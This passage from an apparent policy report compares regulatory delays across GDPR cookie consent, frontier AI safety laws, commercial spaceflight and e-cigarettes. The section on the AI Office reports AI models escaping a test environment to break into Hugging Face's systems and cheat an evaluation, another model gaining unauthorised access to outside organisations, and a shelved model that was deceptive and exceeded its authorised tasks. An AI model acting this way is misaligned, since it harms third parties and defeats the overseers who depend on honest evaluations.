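Many websites bought their pop-ups from consent management platforms, companies whose software asks visitors for permission and records the answer. In September 2019, 16 months after the deadline, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, checked the 10,000 most popular websites in the UK. They were able to analyse 680 that used one of the five leading platforms, and tested each pop-up against three conditions:

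- The visitor must actively agree, for example by clicking a button. Scrolling down the page doesn't count.
- Rejecting everything must take no more clicks than accepting everything.
- No optional box may be ticked in advance.

Only 80 of the 680 sites (11.8%) met all three conditions. About a third treated actions such as visiting or scrolling as consent. Half had no "reject all" button, and 56% had ticked optional boxes in advance. Of the 80 sites that passed, 73 used the same platform, Quantcast. Under 2% of the 401 sites using the other four platforms passed.

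Companies had a financial reason to resist. In an experiment with 40 people in the United States, Nouwens and colleagues found that removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Suppose a site has a million visitors a year and earns an extra €0.10 from each one who consents. Hiding the button would bring in about €22,000 more a year. If the site had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fined each year, the fine would have to be about €22 million to cancel out the gain.

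Later studies show some improvement, but they measure different things.

*A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived web pages to follow sites in 30 countries from 2018 to 2024, looking only for a way to reject cookies anywhere in the banner. *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (Grossman, Smith and colleagues, 2025) classified banners by hand on sites inside and outside the EU. *A Cross-Country Analysis of GDPR Cookie Banners* (Nouwens, Kristensen and colleagues, 2025) returned to minimum legal conditions and compared several countries.

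| When | Sites | Test | Share that passed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | 2,479 European sites with a banner throughout the study | Visitors can accept or reject | 3% | Dimova and colleagues |
| September 2019 | 680 UK sites using five platforms | Three minimum conditions | 12% | Nouwens and colleagues |
| September 2024 | The same 2,479 European sites | Visitors can accept or reject | 31% | Dimova and colleagues |
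| December 2024 | Relevant sites among 2,579 inside and outside the EU | Full compliance, judged by hand | 45% | Grossman and colleagues |
| Published 2025 | Leading sites in several countries | Minimum legal conditions | 15% | Nouwens and colleagues |

Only the two rows from Dimova and colleagues cover the same sites using the same method, so they are the best evidence of a trend. But the archives missed about half of the banners that the researchers could find by hand. The 45% figure also includes manipulative banners. Grossman and colleagues found that 38% of the compliant banners used size, colour or position to draw attention to the "accept" button, so only about 28% of relevant sites had a compliant banner without this kind of manipulation.

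### The advertising industry's consent framework

Many of these pop-ups use a common system, the Transparency and Consent Framework, built by IAB Europe, the trade association for online advertising. When someone opens a news site, companies bid in a fraction of a second to show that person an advert, and each bidder needs to know whether it may use the visitor's data. To tell them, the site's consent platform turns the visitor's choices into a short code, the TC String, which is sent with the request for bids and which every participating company can read.

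Work on the framework started in February 2017, according to *Explaining consent management platform* (Rijo, 2026). IAB Europe (2018) published the draft specifications on 8 March 2018 and took comments until 8 April, two days before regulators adopted their final guidelines on consent. It launched the finished version on 25 April, one month before the deadline, and urged publishers to adopt it immediately (IAB Europe, 2018).

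On 30 October 2018, the French regulator, CNIL, issued a formal notice that Osborne Clarke treats as an early challenge to IAB Europe's framework. IAB Europe released version 2.0 of the framework in August 2019, after a 12-month review that included meetings with national regulators, according to SCL's *IAB updates framework to increase transparency in digital advertising* (2019).

The Belgian Data Protection Authority, which had received complaints since 2019, ruled in February 2022 that the framework broke the GDPR. The main faults, listed in its *The BE DPA to restore order to the online advertising industry* (2022), were that IAB Europe had no valid legal basis for processing the TC String and that the pop-ups were too vague for people to understand what would happen to their data. The authority fined IAB Europe €250,000 and gave it two months to propose corrections. By then, more than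 80% of European websites and apps used the system, according to the consumer group BEUC's *Decision against IAB Europe consent banners* (2022), though BEUC was campaigning on the issue and the figure is probably too high.

The appeals took longer than the GDPR's two-year preparation period. IAB Europe challenged the decision in the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal. The court referred questions to the EU Court of Justice in September 2022. The Belgian authority approved IAB Europe's plan of corrections in January 2023 but suspended it two months later after another appeal.

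In March 2024, the EU Court of Justice held that the TC String can be personal data, and that a trade association can share legal responsibility for it. In May 2025, the Market Court annulled the 2022 decision on procedural grounds but confirmed the breaches and the fine, according to the Belgian Data Protection Authority's *The Market Court rules in the IAB Europe case* (2025). The court also narrowed the case by finding that IAB Europe isn't jointly responsible for the use of people's data in the advertising auctions themselves. IAB Europe (2025) stressed that narrowing and said it could make the remaining changes quickly.

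In January 2026, the same court annulled the regulator's approval of the correction plan, because the plan assumed the wider responsibility and the regulator hadn't given IAB Europe a proper hearing. The regulator must now decide again, according to IAB Europe (2026). Almost eight years after the launch, no binding correction plan was in place.

Meanwhile, the framework became harder to avoid. Since January 2024, Google has required websites that show its adverts in most of Europe to use a consent platform it has certified, and it has made them adopt new versions of the framework. Rijo calls the framework the dominant standard in the region. *Global Vendor List* (Rijo, 2026) puts the number of registered vendors at 953 in October 2026. A publisher that left would have to find another way to tell its advertisers what each visitor had agreed to, so each company that joins gives others more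 reason to stay.

The details have changed more than the basic method. Version 2.2, released in May 2023, required vendors to get consent before building advertising profiles or personalising adverts, where previously they could claim a "legitimate interest". The Belgian authority had ordered IAB Europe to prohibit such claims, so the case may have changed practice even while appeals held up the formal corrections. But a visitor can still give hundreds of companies permission with one click. The European Commission's *Study on “Online advertising at the crossroads of different regulatory frameworks”* (2026) concludes that much innovation in the market has moved away from the aims of EU privacy law.

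Existing practice clearly became entrenched in this case, but the two-year wait was probably not the main cause. IAB Europe launched the framework in response to the deadline, and it spread after the GDPR applied. Applying the law a year earlier might only have produced a more hurried version of the framework. Regulators had a better opportunity to intervene in March 2018, when the draft was public. Few websites depended on it yet, so a quick ruling would have cost the industry far less than one in 2022.

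### France gives websites more time

CNIL later added a second delay. In July 2019, it published guidelines under which scrolling down a page no longer counted as consent to cookies, but said it would give websites about a year to adapt. The duty was already law and the regulator was holding back penalties, as in the EU's enforcement-free year for general-purpose AI models.

Two digital-rights groups, La Quadrature du Net and Caliopen, asked France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, to overturn CNIL's decision to give companies extra time. They argued that the GDPR's consent standard had applied since May 2018 and that CNIL couldn't suspend it. The court rejected the challenge in October 2019. It held that a regulator has discretion over how to use its enforcement powers, and that CNIL could reasonably help companies adapt while still enforcing other cookie rules.

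By then, CNIL had tied the end of the period to a more detailed recommendation it had yet to publish. It released a draft in January 2020, adopted the final text that September and gave websites until the end of March 2021. The extra year had become about 20 months, and websites did not have to change this practice until nearly three years after the GDPR began to apply.

Dimova and colleagues found no jump in the number of banners with a reject option in their French sample, either after the draft recommendation or when the extra time ended. On 31 December 2021, CNIL fined Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022, 16% more French sites had a reject option, and another 22% added one by September, after Google had announced a new banner.

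The French sample has only 81 sites that had a banner throughout the study, and one of the researchers works at CNIL. Reject options also spread elsewhere in Europe in 2022, when the privacy group noyb was filing complaints against hundreds of websites, so the French fines were probably not the only cause. Even so, websites responded much more to fines against two large companies than to the end of the preparation period.

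### Delay, vague rules or weak enforcement

The poor banners of 2019 could have come from the two-year wait, from vague rules, or from weak enforcement once the rules applied.

The effect of the wait is the hardest to isolate, because the GDPR began to apply throughout the EU on the same day, so researchers have no member state without a preparation period for comparison. But the habits in question were older than the wait. EU law had required consent for most cookies since an amendment in 2009, and nearly half of websites already had a cookie notice in January 2018. Nouwens and colleagues cite a four-year study of that older rule in which 49% of sites placed cookies before getting consent, and the share of sites breaking the rule stayed the same throughout. Websites can therefore ignore a privacy rule for years after it takes effect, with or without a preparation period.

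Unclear wording explains some compliance failures better than others. It doesn't explain why more than half of the UK sites used pre-ticked boxes in 2019, because the GDPR's recitals rule them out. The duty to offer an easy way to refuse was less clear. National regulators disagreed on whether the "reject" button had to appear beside "accept", and Italy's guidance discouraged giving the two equal treatment. This left companies room to decide for themselves what compliance looked like, as in Edelman's account of employment law.

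Dimova and colleagues found that reject options were more common in countries whose regulators had published guidelines on cookies (a correlation of 0.62) and in countries with more enforcement cases (0.42). These correlations don't establish that guidelines work better than enforcement, because the comparison covers only 23 countries, and those that care most about privacy may both publish more guidance and have websites that are more willing to offer a reject option. Denmark had the highest share of sites with a reject option, 61%, without any recorded fines. Slovakia reached 43% with neither guidelines nor recorded cases, perhaps because its websites copied changes made elsewhere.

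The evidence for weak enforcement is stronger because it includes changes over time. In May 2021, noyb sent complaints to more than 500 websites that used the platform OneTrust, and 42% of them had fixed the problems by August. Neither the law nor the preparation period had changed in those three months. The French record points the same way, since CNIL had published its detailed recommendation more than a year before the fines, and clear guidance alone had not been enough.

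The effects of fines and guidance are still hard to separate completely. When CNIL fined Google, it also gave every other website a concrete example of an illegal banner. A company that changed its design in 2022 may have feared a fine, or may only then have understood what the regulator wanted.

For AI rules, the GDPR is most useful as a guide to phase-ins such as the one in Illinois, where developers can already read the duties that will apply in 2028. It suggests that many companies will leave visible changes until the last few weeks, and that what they do afterwards will depend heavily on whether anyone checks. It is a much weaker guide to a moratorium, because a developer waiting for an unwritten law has nothing definite to prepare for, whereas websites that waited until May 2018 knew what the law would require. The advertising industry's habits also couldn't change the GDPR's text during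 the two years, because the EU had already settled it. If legislators haven't yet written the rule, companies' existing practice can influence its text as well as its interpretation.

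## Whether companies' own practice became the law

AI companies began publishing safety frameworks in 2023, about two years before any law required one, so legislators had company documents to work from when they wrote frontier AI laws. They largely adopted the companies' method, in which each developer writes and publishes its own framework. But they left out the most demanding promise in some of those documents, to hold back a model that is too dangerous.

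### From company policy to statute

After Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each adopted a framework, companies jointly made similar promises in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Twenty companies signed, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS. They pledged to withhold models whose risks they considered unacceptable, but no government can penalise a company for breaking the pledge.

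The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 gave the same approach some legal weight, because developers can use the Code to show how they meet their duties under the AI Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. In September 2025, California made publishing a framework a legal duty. New York and Illinois followed, and the draft Great American AI Act would extend the duty nationwide.

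California's SB 1047 complicates this sequence. The 2024 bill already required developers to write a safety protocol, along with duties that companies had not accepted. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53 in 2025, which kept the framework and dropped the heaviest duties. The companies' method was therefore already in American bills by 2024, so the delay after the veto can't have put it there.

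### What nine texts have in common

CSIS compared nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a proposal that Anthropic published to influence legislators. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a redacted version, assess their models' risks and take steps to reduce them. All except Anthropic's proposal also include security measures, such as protecting a model's files from theft.

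CSIS found that the strictest state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. The pattern is real, but it rests on only six bills. Three are now law. When CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026, the Michigan and Massachusetts bills were still pending, and only SB 1047 had clearly failed. The California and New York legislatures had also passed stricter texts than the ones that took effect. California's governor vetoed the stricter bill, and New York's signed it only on condition that lawmakers soften it.

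CSIS suggests that SB 53 then had a "lock-in effect", because New York and Massachusetts quickly moved towards its terms. Both adopted its $500 million revenue threshold, for example. Although copying California weakened the New York bill in some ways, it also broadened the bill's definition of a catastrophe. An earlier version required at least 100 deaths, while the final one lowered this to 50 and added the risk of losing control of a model.

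There were other reasons to copy a lighter law. In December 2025, the same month Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened the federal funding of states with "onerous" ones. A law that resembles existing ones is also cheap to comply with. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), developers ready for the California and New York laws won't need significant new spending to comply with the Illinois law for more than a year. That makes such a law easier to pass, but it also means the Illinois law changes little until its audits begin.

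### Shutdown and outside evaluation

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely, including copies and lightly modified versions. This was one of the bill's most controversial requirements. It is especially hard to meet for an openly released model, because the developer can't switch off copies on other people's computers. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan includes a shutdown requirement like this.

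This is weak evidence that company practice had become entrenched. CSIS reports that EU legislators, even those who wanted the strictest rules, also never considered requiring developers to build a way to shut down their models, so SB 1047 was already unusual in including that duty. EU law does let the Commission order a company to withdraw or recall a model.

Outside evaluation is a better test, because legislators repeatedly put it into bills and took it out again.

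| Text | What happened to outside evaluation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Added in July 2025, then removed; developers disclose whether they use outside evaluators | CSIS |
| New York RAISE Act | In the first version, then removed; disclosure as in California | CSIS |
| EU Code of Practice | Required, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe enough or the developer can't find qualified evaluators | CSIS |
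| Massachusetts S. 2630 (pending in June 2026) | Optional, with disclosure | CSIS |
| Michigan H.B. 4668 (pending in June 2026) | Required | CSIS |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audit of compliance from January 2028 | Latham & Watkins |
| Draft Great American AI Act | Audit every six months by a licensed organisation, which also judges whether safeguards are adequate | Future of Privacy Forum |

In New York, the requirement met fierce opposition. In Europe, companies complained that it went beyond the AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the code's working group on technical safeguards, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exceptions in the final code are a compromise between these positions. The second exception could matter a lot, because few evaluators are qualified to test a frontier model.

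Illinois kept an outside check, but it is narrower than it may appear from the table. Latham & Watkins explain that the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations and assess the company's internal controls. None of this requires the auditor to test a model. Suppose a developer says in its framework that it will let a model attack each of 20 practice networks once, and the model breaks into 4. The auditor could confirm that the developer had fully followed its framework, even though an outside evaluator who allowed ten attempts at each network might find that the model could break into 13.

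The draft federal act comes closer to that second kind of check. Its auditors would have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate for catastrophic risks, and the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the government could order extra audits after a serious incident. So the trend isn't simply towards weaker rules. California and New York dropped outside evaluation in 2025, but Illinois adopted audits in 2026, and members of Congress from both parties have since proposed stricter ones.

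### Did the same people write both?

The laws and the company frameworks may look alike because the same people worked on them, whether or not company practice had become entrenched. CSIS prefers this explanation and calls it coevolution. Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU code. Rishi Bommasani worked on both the code and the California report that followed the bill's veto. Many of the same campaign groups were active in the US and Europe, some with the same funders, and mostly the same few companies commented on every text.

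Governments also contributed ideas that companies later had to follow. The usual American threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. Officials chose the number as a stopgap, but state legislators kept it after Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. The list probably misses newer models, because developers rarely publish how much computation they use.

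Shared authorship better explains which ideas reached legislators than which ones became law. The California report recommended both outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. SB 53 kept the whistleblower protection, which burdens companies little, but dropped outside evaluation, which many companies opposed. If the experts had decided the outcome, both recommendations should have had a good chance of becoming law.

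An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed too great a risk, but legislators removed this too. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had already made a similar pledge. Legislators therefore wrote only some of what companies had promised into law. They required developers to publish a framework, but mostly left them to decide whether to hold back a dangerous model.

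There is too little evidence to tell how much of this the companies caused. CSIS says the likely reasons for dropping limits on release were industry opposition and a concern that such rules were too prescriptive. Legislators might have decided the rules were too prescriptive without any lobbying, particularly since nobody had a test that could show when a model was too dangerous to release.

### Holding a company to a document it can rewrite

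The form of these laws is now clearly fixed, with each developer writing, publishing and following its own framework. The content is still up to the company, which can choose its own thresholds and tests and change them later. Under the Illinois act, a company that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. California's law is similar.

Suppose a developer's framework promises extra safeguards for any model that breaks into more than 10 of the 20 practice networks, and its new model breaks into 13. If the developer releases the model without the safeguards, Illinois can fine it up to $1 million. But if the developer first raises the threshold to 15 and publishes a justification in time, it can release the model without the safeguards and still comply with its framework.

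The law still makes a difference, because the company can't quietly ignore its promise. It has to explain publicly why 15 is safe when it previously said 10, and journalists, customers and courts can compare the two versions. From 2028, the Illinois auditors will also look for cases where a developer departed from its framework without changing it. These checks work best against carelessness and do much less to stop a company that is willing to defend a weaker promise openly.

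Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. The company published the new policy and Karnofsky defended it at length, which is roughly what the laws require of a company that changes its framework. SB 53's requirement to justify changes would not have preserved the commitment. A company can also keep its voluntary policy separate from the framework it publishes to comply with the law, in which case the legal duty may not cover its voluntary promises.

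These laws could even discourage ambitious promises. A developer may have to pay a penalty if it promises to pause and then doesn't, but not if it never made the promise. Developers' lawyers therefore have a reason to recommend vaguer frameworks, and that incentive will grow as more states make frameworks binding. No good evidence shows that Anthropic changed its policy for this reason. It argued publicly that a commitment to pause makes little sense unless other developers and governments act likewise.

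The size of the penalty matters too. The Illinois duty to publish a framework applies only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a first fine of $1 million is always less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million.

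EU law can also keep a company from taking back its promises. Christoph explains that if a developer in talks with the Commission offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding. The company then can't relax them just by publishing a new document. An American legislature could get part of this benefit by requiring developers to give notice before weakening a threshold, which would leave time for objections before the release.

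Illinois ties its law to industry practice in another way, by requiring a developer's framework to describe how it incorporates "industry consensus best practices", among other standards. As with custom in negligence cases, this could pressure careless companies or protect them, depending on how good the common practice is. CSIS quotes a 2025 index in which the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangers such as biological attacks.

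### The EU's year without penalties

During the year when the EU's duties for general-purpose models were binding but not yet enforceable, the European Commission's AI Office relied on cooperation. The Commission's guidance for companies, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says the office received information from developers and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how developers assess and reduce risks. Developers also had to notify the Commission when they knew they were building one of the most advanced models.

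The office calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice" and planned to keep using them after it gained its formal powers in August. It reserves those powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Wilson Sonsini, a law firm, therefore advised developers to expect more dialogues but also to prepare for formal requests.

The period gave the Commission more information than a moratorium would have, since the duties were binding and most of the relevant companies had signed the code. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers, describes supervision before August as "very cooperative". But the Commission's guidance contains no example of a practice that a company changed as a result. Outsiders can't tell whether the dialogues improved companies' tests or only made officials familiar with those tests.

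The Commission also used the time to prepare its procedures. On 20 July 2026, 13 days before its powers began, it adopted *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out how it will evaluate models and conduct cases that could lead to fines. It can demand a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and any level of access that the developer gives its own employees. It can also make a developer turn off logging that would reveal what the Commission's testers did, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train its next model to pass them.

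In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it finds initial evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. Otherwise, a company that receives preliminary findings has at least 21 days to answer them. The rules do not require the Commission to use a particular test, so it can choose better ones as they appear.

Staffing was less advanced. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported the size of the evaluation unit in late July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), summarising a New York Times article, reported that the safety unit had about 40 people by early October. Christoph cites the policy group Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The year of preparation seems to have produced good powers but too few staff to use them widely.

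### What the Commission has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, they went to more than 30 developers, with questions about safety and copyright. If the safety unit had to read every reply, it would have little more than one person per developer. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the office, so the companies in closest dialogue with it may not have received one at first.

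Two incidents that summer made the office's work more urgent. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on an evaluation. An Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both developers voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

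Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says that in November the Commission asked both companies for more details about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. By early December, the Commission was assessing the replies and had not yet opened formal proceedings. Bloomberg reported that proceedings could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

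Christoph had argued in May that early information requests would expose gaps in how companies followed the code "before those gaps harden into accepted practice". The office did act early, much faster than France's regulator did on cookie banners. But requesting information is easier than making companies change, and no formal decision has yet required a company to change a practice. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three campaign groups complain that the most demanding duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computation and test results.

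The incidents also exposed a possible gap in the law. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model's release, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers a model that escapes during a test. If it does, the EU may have little power over some of the riskiest things developers do. Any gap comes from the text that legislators adopted in 2024, not from the grace period. But because nobody could enforce the law for a year, regulators had less reason to find out what it covered. Illinois will address part of the problem by requiring large developers to report quarterly on catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

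### When companies went further than the law

Not all company practice has weakened. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff much the same access as its own employees. It compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

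No American law in force required access this deep. The Illinois audits were more than a year away, and they will mainly check compliance with the act. People who expect delay to entrench existing practice would not have predicted that two leading companies would allow this much scrutiny. The change also goes well beyond the disclosure rule that California and New York chose, which only requires developers to say whether they use outsiders.

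The law may still have helped prompt the companies' announcements. OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the EU code, which includes a qualified duty to use outside evaluators, and the Commission's autumn requests covered external evaluation. The companies had also just suffered embarrassing security incidents and may have wanted to restore trust. The announcements came too close to all of these events for anyone to separate the causes.

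Companies also sometimes enforce their own standards, as OpenAI did when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had fallen short in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters article from September 2026, says that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. The decision probably cost OpenAI some revenue, and OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November instead.

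This is good evidence that internal tests can stop a release, but OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, because customers don't want a model that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. A harder case would be a model that works well for customers but is dangerous in the hands of criminals. Anthropic restricted Mythos in that situation, although CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled the company to do so.

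The embedded evaluators also depend on the companies' goodwill. A developer chooses whom to admit and what they may examine, and it could decline to renew the arrangement after a critical report. The Commission can demand comparable access under its new regulation even if the developer objects, but it first needs people who know how to use that access.

Developers' contracts with outside evaluators could make the law harder to enforce. When the Commission appoints an outside expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether that expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A contract doesn't automatically exclude an expert, but it could count against the groups that now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which are among the most experienced evaluators. If developers sign up more evaluators before the Commission begins its own evaluations, it will have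 fewer independent experts to choose from.

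## Whether postponements end, and whether early rules can be corrected

Advocates of waiting assume that a delay will end on schedule and that a bad early law will be hard to undo. Critics expect legislators to keep extending the delay, but think they could amend an early law once its faults became clear. American rules on spaceflight and e-cigarettes provide evidence on whether delays end on schedule. The EU's AI Act provides evidence on that and on whether early laws can be corrected.

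### Eight years that became twenty-three

In 2004, a private craft called SpaceShipOne carried a person into space. Congress expected companies to begin selling seats soon, and it barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial launches, from proposing most rules for the safety of people on board. According to SpacePolicyOnline's *FAA Reauthorization Clears Congress, Extends Learning Period*, legislators wanted to see enough flights to work out which rules were needed, and set this "learning period" at eight years. Companies still had to tell passengers in writing about the risks and that the government had not certified the vehicle.

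Commercial human spaceflights came much more slowly than Congress had expected. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025) records almost none between 2004 and 2018, so there was little experience to learn from when the period was first due to end in 2012. That was a fair reason for an extension, but it weakened as flights became more frequent. The 2024 version of the report counts 15 flights from 2004 to 2020 and 26 from January 2021 to March 2024. Congress still extended the period several more times.

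Congress extended the learning period for commercial human spaceflight in laws that members had other strong reasons to pass. SpaceRef's *FAA Extends Safety Regulations “Learning Period” for Commercial Human Spaceflight* reports that one extension was part of a stopgap spending law that kept the government open. The next major extension was in a 1,083-page aviation act, and the latest was in the annual defence act.

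| Law | End date it set | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act, 2004 | 1 October 2012 | Congressional Research Service |
| Extensions up to 2015 | 1 October 2023 | SpaceNews |
| Short extensions, beginning with the spending law of autumn 2023 | 11 May 2024 | Congressional Research Service |
| Aviation act, May 2024 | 1 January 2025 | SpacePolicyOnline |
| Defence act, December 2024 | 1 January 2028 | Congressional Research Service |

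Even if the period ends in January 2028, the FAA can only start proposing rules then. In 2023, the agency expected a final rule to take about five years from the creation of an advisory committee that April, including 18 months for the committee's recommendations. If the other three and a half years of work starts in January 2028, the final rule will arrive in mid-2031.

### What the government learned about spaceflight

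By May 2025, companies had flown 51 missions with people on board. One of the 36 suborbital flights, which reach space without circling the Earth, had failed catastrophically. That flight, a 2014 test of Virgin Galactic's SpaceShipTwo, killed one crew member and injured another. No paying passenger had died.

That is a good record, but 51 flights are too few to establish that spaceflight is safe. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to keep the estimated risk of losing a crew to 1 in 270. To be 95% confident from flights alone that the risk was that low, a regulator would need about 800 flights in a row without losing a crew. Companies flew about ten missions between April 2024 and May 2025, and at that rate 800 flights would take nearly 90 years. NASA relies on engineering analysis of the design instead.

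In 2015, Congress ordered the FAA to report on voluntary safety standards, choose measures of the industry's readiness for rules and commission an independent review. RAND, a research organisation, published that review in 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, RAND found the FAA's measures too vague for a scientifically valid assessment, and the agency had set no targets for them. RAND did not find that the ban had helped companies develop standards. It recommended that Congress let the ban expire and give the FAA enough resources to do the work.

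The FAA also thought the ban should end, and suggested that the lack of rules might be one reason companies had produced so few standards. The industry disagreed. Its advisory committee to the FAA wrote that the time for rules would come when flights were "routine and the flight rates substantial, which could take decades". A senior SpaceX executive warned that premature rules could freeze the technology at an early stage and slow improvements in safety.

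SpaceX's concern is reasonable when a few companies fly very different vehicles. The FAA's answer was to write rules that set a level of performance and leave the design to the company. Operators also worried that rules would expose confidential information, but RAND found no quantifiable evidence for that. Congress sided with the industry in December 2024 and this time asked for no further reports on readiness.

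The 2004 law also included an exception that let the FAA write rules about a design or practice if it caused a death, a serious injury or a dangerous near miss. The 2014 crash met that condition, but the FAA wrote no new rule, and the accident investigators didn't recommend one. Such an exception permits a regulator to act, which is much weaker than requiring it to.

Spaceflight is good evidence that a temporary ban on regulation can last far longer than legislators planned. It is weaker evidence that the delay did much harm, because few people fly and the passengers have accepted the risk. With frontier AI, people harmed by a cyberattack or an engineered disease would not have agreed to the risk.

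### E-cigarettes and the 2017 deferral

In 2016, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) brought e-cigarettes under a law that requires the agency to review new tobacco products before companies can sell them. The FDA reviews whether selling a product is appropriate for protecting public health, counting both smokers who might switch and young people who might start. Because e-cigarettes were already widely on sale, the FDA delayed enforcing the requirement. In *An Epidemic Continues*, Woodcock (2021), then acting head of the FDA, told Congress that the agency expected many products to stay on the market unreviewed for up to three years. In August 2017, the FDA extended the period to August 2022.

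Teenagers' use of e-cigarettes then rose sharply. In 2017, 11.7% of American high-school students had used one in the past month, and in 2018, 20.8% had (Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues, 2018, *Notes from the Field*). The share was 27.5% in 2019, according to *Characteristics of e-Cigarette Use Behaviors Among US Youth, 2020*.

The postponement probably didn't cause most of this rise. Cullen and colleagues attribute the growth in 2018 mainly to devices such as JUUL, which looked like a USB stick, contained a lot of nicotine and came in flavours that appealed to teenagers. Under the FDA's original plan, many products could have stayed on sale until about August 2019 anyway. But the new date would have allowed them three more years on sale without review, while the harm was becoming obvious.

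Health groups sued, and in May 2019 a federal court struck down the postponement because the FDA had not first asked for public comment. While the court was deciding on a new deadline, manufacturers said they couldn't finish their applications without more formal guidance, and that there were too few accredited laboratories to run the tests. AI developers could make similar arguments about evaluation standards and qualified evaluators.

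The judge didn't accept the argument about guidance. Grimm (2019), in *American Academy of Pediatrics et al v. Food and Drug Administration*, noted that the FDA had published draft guidance in 2016 and finalised it in much the same form in June 2019, and had also offered companies informal advice. Grimm described "a shockingly low rate of filings" and concluded that companies would do little without a deadline.

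The health groups wanted applications within four months. The FDA warned that such a short deadline could abruptly clear the market and send former smokers back to cigarettes, so Grimm allowed ten months. Here the entrenchment came from users rather than company routines. After years of unreviewed sales, many adults had come to rely on the products, and removing them quickly had become a health risk.

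### The e-cigarette market when review began

The court set a deadline of 12 May 2020 and later moved it to 9 September because of the pandemic. By then, little more than a year after the court first set a deadline, more than 550 companies had applied for permission to sell over 6.5 million products. The FDA had encouraged companies to apply for three years without getting that response.

The market these applications covered was large and still changing. *Changes in Sales of Tobacco and Nicotine Replacement Therapy Products* found that sales peaked at 17.2 million units in the four weeks to 19 September 2020. Use among high-school students had fallen from its 2019 peak to 19.6%, but 3.6 million young people still used e-cigarettes.

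Companies had also changed what they sold. According to *E-cigarette Unit Sales, by Product and Flavor Type*, disposable devices rose from 10.3% of sales in August 2019 to 19.8% in May 2020. In February 2020, the FDA began to focus enforcement on flavoured products with replaceable cartridges, which may have led some buyers to switch to disposables, although the shift had begun months earlier. A regulator that waits may end up reviewing a different product from the one that first concerned it.

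The deadline brought in applications much faster than the FDA could judge them. Nine months later, Woodcock told Congress that the FDA had begun scientific review of just over a thousand products and authorised none. In March 2026, more than 6,000 types of e-cigarette were on sale in the US and the FDA had authorised 39, according to GAO's *Efforts to Stop the Sale of Thousands of Unauthorized E-Cigarette Products* (2026). The FDA authorised four more that May (FDA, 2026).

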